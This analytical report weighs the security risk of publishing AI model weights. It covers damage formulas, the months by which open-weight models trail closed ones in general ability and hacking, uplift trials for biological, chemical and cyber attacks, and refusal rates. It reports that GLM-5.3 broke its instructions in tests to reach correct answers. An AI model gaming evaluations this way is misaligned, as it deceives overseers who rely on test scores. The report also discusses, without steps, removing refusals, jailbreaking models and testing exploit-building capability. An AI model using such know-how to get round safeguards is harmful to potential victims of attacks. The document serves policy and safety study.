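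Risk analysts commonly multiply attempts, chances of success and damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI from records of past attacks, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage. Expected damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine cases. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, so A and D may be harder to estimate than s.

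The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose attackers make 200 serious attempts a year, and publishing the weights raises their chance of success from 3% to 5%. That increase of 0.02 means four more attempts succeed each year. If each successful attempt does $10 million of damage, the extra damage is $40 million a year.

| | Defenders avert $25 million a year | Defenders avert $50 million a year |
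|---|---|---|
| Extra damage by attackers, per year | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net extra harm per year | $15 million | −$10 million |
| Net extra harm over L = 0.4 years | $6 million | −$4 million |

In the first case publishing causes $6 million of extra harm, and in the second it avoids $4 million. If the replacement time, L, were 0.8 years, both totals would double, to $12 million and $8 million. L changes the size of the result but not its sign. Evidence that a rival will publish within weeks therefore shows that the decision matters little, but it doesn't show that publishing is safe.

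The sign of the net effect depends on whether B is more or less than $40 million. If we instead fix B at $25 million, publishing does net harm when it raises the chance of success by more than 1.25 percentage points. An experiment that put the rise between 0.5 and 4 points would therefore not settle the question, even if the researchers ran it carefully.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a free model without refusals may lead more people to attempt attacks. Murray and colleagues found that AI increased both the number and quality of attacks. If publication raised attempts from 200 to 260 in the example, successes would rise from 6 to 13 a year, causing an extra $70 million of damage a year. The $50 million a year that defenders avert would no longer offset this, and the release would cause $8 million of net harm over 0.4 years.

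It also assumes that withholding delays everyone equally. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or train a copy on the model's answers, while a small defender has to wait. In the paper's model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

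Using separate delays for attackers and defenders can change whether publishing causes or prevents harm overall. If attackers in the example would find a substitute after 0.3 years and defenders after 0.6, publishing adds 0.3 × $40 million = $12 million of damage and averts 0.6 × $25 million = $15 million. The release then prevents a net $3 million of harm, whereas with a single L of 0.4 years it caused a net $6 million. But Commey adds a third group, casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Publishing gives them nearly all of the model's capability, and if they do most of the damage, the release again causes net harm.

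Rates also change over time, because defenders may be slower than attackers to put a new model to use. Suppose attackers do $40 million of extra damage a year from the start, while defenders avert $50 million a year but only after the first 0.2 years. Over a replacement time of 0.4 years, attackers do $16 million of extra damage and defenders avert $10 million. The two amounts become equal only when the replacement time reaches a full year. Defenders would break even sooner if the extra damage shrinks, as it may when software makers fix the flaws that the model can find.

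D is an average, so a very rare, very large disaster can account for most of it without appearing in any record of past attacks. B covers only the harm that defenders prevent, so it leaves out the value of research, privacy and competition. Commey's model includes those benefits, as well as a one-time penalty for being unable to recall the weights. Each of the four release policies he compared was best for some of the values he tried.

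Finally, the formula treats each release as a separate event, although one can speed up the next. Tse and colleagues count it as a benefit that researchers with little money can build on published models, but this also shortens the wait for a more capable model. Each release also raises s_closed for its successor, which creates the cumulative risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about. Suppose five releases in turn each raise attackers' chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. Each adds only $8 million of damage a year to the baseline left by the previous release, but together they add $40 million.

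Krueger, the professor who testified to Canadian legislators, makes a similar point about companies in *marginal risk is bs*. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and any company can make its contribution look smaller by releasing more often in smaller steps. He concedes that adding the risks this way overstates the total when several models could cause the same disaster. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. They could also report both. In the example, the fifth release adds $8 million a year compared with the most dangerous models already available, and $40 million a year compared with the world before modern AI, if no model before these five helped attackers.

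## How long closed models keep their lead

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. Some of the spread arises because the lag varies by skill, and some because people use different methods to convert test scores into months.

### From scores to months

The first step is to put all the models on one scale. They have rarely all taken the same tests, so researchers often use item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For a model of ability a and a task of difficulty d, that amounts to:

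> Chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One that is 400 points better succeeds ten times out of eleven.

The second step is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the open model's release date minus the date a closed model first reached the same score.

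The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores higher at 153.5. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release to Kimi K2.6's, the lag is 153 days, or about five months.

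If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and the lag 256 days. Its uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, is much wider than two points, so a lag calculated from one release is rough, and an average over several releases is steadier.

A lag also doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed model is now. By yaroslavvb's count, GLM-5.2 arrived 3.4 months after a closed model with the same score, 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know in June how long open-weight models would take to reach that score.

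### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 index points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the comparison for the period since January 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The points in the two estimates may not be the same size. In October, 7 points was roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but Edwards and Emberson's May table puts those two models less than 3 points apart, so it is safer to compare the lags in months. Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the May finding gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. With that much uncertainty, the change from three months to four is weak evidence that closed models are extending their lead.

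Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind on this measure, compared with 3.4 months on another.

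### Hacking

For security, how far open models lag closed ones in hacking matters more than how far they lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports two kinds of test on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by who could normally do them: 18 suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 required experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex,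 which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold in the network and made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

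AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro's lag on the network attack was evidently longer than seven months.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Those conditions make both open and closed models look more capable, so they matter more for judging how dangerous a model is than for measuring the lag between them. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not optimize its set-up for them. It also cautioned that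 the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Two other measurements fall in the same range. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of 131 days. Lyptus Research rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. Across 291 tasks, it found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. Since 2024, the task length for the best models has also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could do tasks about half as long as closed models could on the same date. The result depends heavily on the token budget. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

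Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. The test, ExploitBench, gives credit for each stage a model reaches on the way to a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The last stage is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier report, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

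In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before Kimi K3, completed it in six of ten, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 caught up in little more than three months if one success is enough, but it had not caught up if the standard is success in most attempts.

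### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is a useful starting point for measuring a lag because its ability to build exploits was so new. In an Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days (4.2 months) later, and published its weights on 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after the Mythos Preview announcement. The 143-day gap is the better measure of when anyone could run such a model without supervision.

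The interval counts as a lag only if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The two models were roughly level at building working exploits in tests by Fasano and colleagues, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). Chance alone could easily produce this difference of 1.5 percentage points, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points, and wider if many of the attempts targeted the same flaws.

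Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is about February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out, two months before Mythos Preview.

The two results differ because Anthropic's count covers one skill, while the index Barry used, Epoch AI's hacking version of its main index, combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model constructs exploits, but they use different targets and require the model to carry out different amounts of the attack. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Such training could help a model match Mythos Preview on some tasks while it still trails on others, and an index averages over all of them.

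The lag may have been even shorter for finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in June, ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at detecting certain vulnerabilities. The figure of four to five months is more useful for estimating when criminals could obtain a capable exploit-builder. The index is better for comparing overall hacking ability, but calling GLM-5.3 "as good as a February model" would be misleading, because the closed models of February could hardly build exploits at all.

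GLM-5.3's scores may also need checking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed in multistage attacks, but also break its instructions in other tests on the way to correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the answer would give those answers full credit. However, Anthropic is not the only source of evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop exploit code had more than doubled.

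### Do the estimates flatter open models?

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, because the questions and often the answers are on the internet. If open-weight developers do this more than closed developers, public tests will make the lag look too short. The lag here is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open-weight model passing it. Across 17 benchmarks with enough results for both kinds of model, open-weight models in spring 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

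CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2, its own model, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would imply a lag of no more than two months. CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so the lag on that test was more than four months.

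Public and private tests may give different results partly because of how people run them. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. This can't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. Private tests may also cover different skills. Still, the objection has merit, and it also applies to CAISI's hacking estimate, which relies on public benchmarks. That may be one reason CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability.

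The second objection is that closed developers keep their best models to themselves for a time, so the true lag is longer than outsiders can measure. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview before announcing it. This hidden lead matters a great deal for judging which laboratories are ahead, but it matters less for defenders' head start, because a hospital can't use a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. For the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, the head start ran from when they got access until Z.ai published comparable weights. Open-weight developers also test models before announcing them, which offsets some of the hidden lead.

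The third objection is that the lag may be short because open-weight developers use distillation, training on the answers of closed models, which would make them dependent on the companies they are chasing. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that models made this way merely "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The next day, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and cited GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. In Interconnects, Lambert accepted that distillation helps open models keep pace on important benchmarks, though not necessarily by much. He guessed that most hacking ability comes from being extremely good at programming, which developers can teach with public code.

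GLM-5.3 is partial evidence against the idea that followers must copy the particular model they are trying to match. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Z.ai would have had few chances to copy its answers, but GLM-5.3 still came close to it at building exploits within five months. This doesn't rule out distillation from other models, since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April and AISI considered that model's jump in hacking ability comparable. A better test would be whether the lag grows after closed developers make their models' answers harder to collect. If it does, closed developers could lengthen their own lead, and a forecast that assumes a constant lag would be wrong.

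### Lag and replacement time

A government can use the lag to see how long defenders have after a closed model appears. Replacement time instead measures what one developer achieves by withholding its weights. For GLM-5.2, it is how soon someone else would have published an equally good model if Z.ai had never published its own.

For a closed developer with the best model, the lead and the replacement time are the same. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, anyone could have had a model that good at building exploits 143 days sooner. Replacement time is usually much shorter for a developer that publishes weights and is already behind the leaders, because several competitors are at about the same level.

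One way to estimate how long the lead lasts is to compare release dates. This method takes each model that was the best open-weight model when it came out and finds the next open-weight model from a different developer that scored at least as high. The first row of the table uses Epoch's index of general ability, and the other rows use results on hacking.

| Leading open-weight model | Weights published | Equal or better model from another developer | Weights published | Days |
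|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Kimi K3 | Due 27 July 2026 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | Due 27 July 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | None by 16 October 2026 | | Over 49 |

The last row is unfinished because GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model when Barry published his estimate. Leaving it out would bias the estimate downward, since the longest waits are the most likely to be incomplete. A standard correction divides the total days of waiting by the number of replacements, assuming that a replacement is equally likely to arrive on any day. For the three hacking rows, that gives (41 + 32 + 49) / 2 = 61 days, compared with 37 if GLM-5.3 is ignored. Two replacements are too few for a precise figure, but one or two months is plausible. In the formula for net harm, 61 days means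 L = 0.17 years, less than half the 0.4 in the invented example.

These developers all published their models, so the table shows only how fast rivals followed a published model. Withholding a model could slow rivals, who learn from each other's weights and papers, or persuade them to withhold theirs too. Alibaba did keep a strong model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API. It came out on 31 March 2026 and scores 149.1 in Epoch AI's table, slightly above any earlier open-weight model listed there. Within three weeks, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Alibaba's decision can therefore have delayed public access to that level of general ability by at most 20 days.

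None of this applies to a joint decision to stop publishing. If every Chinese developer stopped at once, the replacement would have to come from outside China. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6, so the wait for a comparable model could be many months. The argument that someone else will publish anyway is strong against restrictions on one company but weaker against an international agreement, if governments could reach one.

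### How earlier forecasts did

In April 2026, Lambert put the delay at 6 to 18 months. Nothing in 2026 supports the upper half of that range for hacking. The 143-day lag in exploit-building is less than five months, but Lambert counted from when a capability exists inside the laboratory. If Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by the end of February, the lag by his count was six months, just within his range. The lag of six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index is also at the short end of the range.

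He did better on the details. He expected open-weight models to stay closer to the leaders in programming than in general ability, and GLM-5.3 fits that. He also asked whether they were really keeping up in hacking at a lag of 6 to 9 months. Later measurements suggest they were, perhaps with a slightly shorter lag. His expectation that the best open-weight models would soon fall further behind in general ability is harder to judge, since Epoch's average lag rose by only a month between October and May.

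In June, Z.ai said it planned to release an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according to thenote.app's summary of an Axios article. Its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, which Axios notes was higher than Fable 5's score. An outside coding test ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5. KrASIA concluded that the gap was narrowing in particular skills but that Z.ai had not overtaken the American companies more broadly. Whether GLM-5.3 rivals Fable depends on the benchmark, and Z.ai didn't name one in advance.

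### Why both sides cite a short lag

Writers use a lag of a few months to argue for opposite policies. The Lawfare commentary treats the spread of Mythos-level models as a reason to put less effort into restricting closed ones. Fasano and colleagues cite the same speed as a warning, writing that the models they had expected "have now arrived" with weak safeguards. AISI concludes that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

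These positions differ over what a government can change. If nothing can stop open-weight releases, a short lag makes restrictions on closed models look futile. If someone could persuade the few leading open-weight developers to wait, a short lag makes doing so look urgent. A longer lag would be just as ambiguous, because it would give defenders more time but also make each closed developer's decision to withhold a model matter more.

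The measured lead is more useful when compared with the time defenders need. A four-month lead is more than enough for a company that can find and fix its flaws in six weeks, but almost useless to one that replaces its equipment every ten years.

### What would settle the claim

A single independent body could measure the lead better by running every leading model, open and closed, on a private set of tasks fixed in advance, with the same token budget and no safeguards. It would need to report separate results for finding flaws, building exploits and carrying out long network attacks. It would also need to record both when defenders first got access to each closed model and when developers published the weights of a comparable model. AISI already does much of this for hacking and plans to keep testing.

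One prediction for such a programme could be that, for each of the next four closed models to set a record in exploit-building, someone will publish weights that achieve at least 90% of its success rate within six months of defenders getting access. If this took longer for two or more of the four models, the claim would be false. GLM-5.3 would have narrowly missed the 90% mark against Mythos Preview, with 50 successes to Mythos Preview's 56 (89%), but the shortfall is well within the margin of error.

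Replacement time is harder to measure because a leading open-weight developer would have to withhold a model that outsiders have tested. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to show much. If Z.ai or Moonshot permanently kept its next record-setting model behind an API, testers could count the days until a competitor published a model that matched it.

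## What published weights add to an attacker's means

A short lag between open-weight and closed models matters for security only if the models let attackers do something they could not do before. Testing this means measuring both how much a capable model adds to ordinary tools such as a search engine and how much published weights add to what attackers can already get from a closed model with its safeguards on. The table uses hypothetical figures to show why the two need separate measurements. Each figure is the share of people who complete some dangerous task.

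| Search engine only | Closed model, safeguards on | Open-weight model, refusals removed | What publishing the weights adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| 5% | 15% | 15% | Nothing, although AI helps a great deal |
| 5% | 18% | 15% | Nothing, because the safeguards fail and the closed model is better |

In all three cases, people with the open-weight model score ten points higher than people with a search engine, but publishing the weights helps attackers only in the first case. The last case is possible because the best closed models are months ahead of the best open ones.

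### How an uplift trial works

The best evidence on what models add to ordinary tools comes from randomised trials. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to groups. Everyone gets the same task, time and internet access, and one group also gets a language model. Graders then mark the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to attribute to chance probably comes from the model.

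Researchers also have to choose how to measure success. Counting the people who finish the whole task comes closest to measuring real danger, but if very few finish, a trial can detect only large effects. Partial progress is easier to detect, but someone who completes nine of ten steps still has no weapon, so the results are harder to interpret.

Until recently, developers seldom published human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial across seven leading developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

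### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for the nonprofit Active Site. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

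The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with models multiplying it by 2.6.

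The partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

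The trial was too small because success was rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The low success rate with models still surprised people who knew the field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and biology specialists for predictions. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with models would finish. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

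The effect was much larger on written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short-answer work, alternating between having models and not, and a few found some of the questions online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

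Amazon tested planning, a task between answering exam questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 people with little scientific training were asked to plan an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Amazon had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

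The model passed that bar only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. In biology, with 139 participants, it did not pass on any measure. The bar was high, and a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would have failed it, so the model may still have helped in biology.

The only trial here that compares two open-weight models is much smaller. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people without scientific training used the company's new open-weight model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

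Reflection AI's trial can't support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because nobody worked without a model. The trial was also tiny, and when two people in ten score above zero, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 56%. Reflection AI doesn't describe removing either model's refusals, so Beam's lower score might partly reflect refusals that an attacker could remove.

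### Why written tests may not carry over

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped with the Active Site trial. Participants in that trial could use o3, but most still failed at the lab work.

One explanation is that experts write the test questions, while a novice has to think of the right question and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models placed their first order for materials sooner than people without access, but they ordered the correct ones no more often.

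Text is also a poor way to teach hands-on lab skills. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy are easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model.

Amazon's results support the same conclusion. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans made with its help, but it produced no material uplift in that field. Good instructions add little if people can find adequate ones elsewhere or fail for other reasons.

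But novices may also have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and 40% of the people with models in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. METR warns that trials could therefore underestimate the real risk, since people may get better at using models. The models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025. Parry's forecasters, whose first predictions had been far too high, 
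still expected after seeing the results that only 7% of people with models would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. That forecast could be too low.

Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's trials of its own models offer only indirect evidence on this. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's safety report on Mythos Preview, people who used that model to write a virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the company's judgement, not a trial result, but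 it concerns people who could pay for a laboratory and trained staff. METR points out that trials with such people are harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

### Trials in hacking

Controlled trials with human attackers are rarer in computer security. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), from Meta, reports one in which people attempted four-phase attacks both with and without a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without, an increase of 22%. Experts completed 6% fewer with it. Chance could easily explain both differences (p = 0.34 and p = 0.75), and no novice finished all four phases within the hour. The model was also two years older than the ones now in dispute. Researchers have run similar trials with defenders. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* that 58 people made fewer mistakes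 looking for scam emails and signs of intrusion when a model helped them.

Most of the evidence on hacking therefore comes from tests of models working alone, such as the exploit counts for GLM-5.3. This is less of a weakness than it would be in biology, because an exploit is software, and a computer can run it and check that it works without anyone needing manual skill. If a model can carry out an attack by itself, a novice adds little beyond choosing the target and paying to run the model. But the test networks have no defenders, and an attacker still has to turn stolen access into money or damage, which may take skills that the tests do not measure.

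Price is one difference between open-weight and closed models. AISI compared prices on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well on the full set of short tasks, cost $0.28. For $1,000, an attacker could run 80 of these tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with V4-Pro. The saving was less useful on the longer simulated attack, because V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices are also not unique to published weights, since a company could sell a closed model cheaply.

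Having to own hardware may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than the price of a task. Tse and colleagues argue that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But they note that this argument is limited, because one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone else.

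### How often safeguards hold

How much published weights help an attacker depends on how much help the safeguards on closed models would have blocked. Most of the uplift trials can't measure this. In the Active Site trial, for example, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the result reflects the models' capabilities and applies equally to an open-weight model of the same ability.

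Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Publishing equally capable weights in mid-2025 would therefore have added little for that kind of question. The finding may not extend to plainly dangerous requests, which filters mainly target, because questions about laboratory troubleshooting look much like ordinary science. Developers have also strengthened safeguards since then, so the same participants might have more trouble today.

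Open-weight models generally have low refusal rates, even before anyone tampers with them. Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to 13 open-weight models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, refused more than 35.9%. Axios reported that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights partly to strengthen its safeguards, but the company was concerned about hacking, so a low score in biology doesn't show that the delay was wasted. Reflection AI was comparing its own product with its rivals', though a rival's model scored best.

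AISI wrote that its hacking tests of open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but the testers still completed them. CAISI calls GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", a milder verdict than that of SaferAI, the nonprofit that got no refusals from it. Anthropic's researchers described GLM-5.3's safeguards as weak. They chose both the requests and the standard for judging a competitor's model, so the independent results deserve more weight, though they agree with Anthropic's.

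Closed models vary much more, as the contrast between SaferAI's results for Claude and Far.ai's results for models from xAI and Google showed. Anthropic's record is uneven too. Fable 5 was jailbroken in June, but Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak it would class as critical in the later Fable 5.1. In the same report, it says Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

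This variation matters because attackers can choose which model to use. If five closed models are good enough for some attack and four of them reliably refuse to help, the attacker uses the fifth. A newly published model should therefore be compared with the least protected closed model of similar ability, and good results for Claude are little evidence of that model's safeguards. A closed developer with poor safeguards also weakens the case for keeping other developers' weights private.

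Amazon's trial offers the most direct evidence that safeguards can reduce what people accomplish. After the radiological result, the company trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues then retested the model, and it no longer passed any of the thresholds. They give no figures for the second test, and Amazon was testing its own model. If Amazon had published the weights, the filter would no longer have applied, and someone could have tried to reverse the training.

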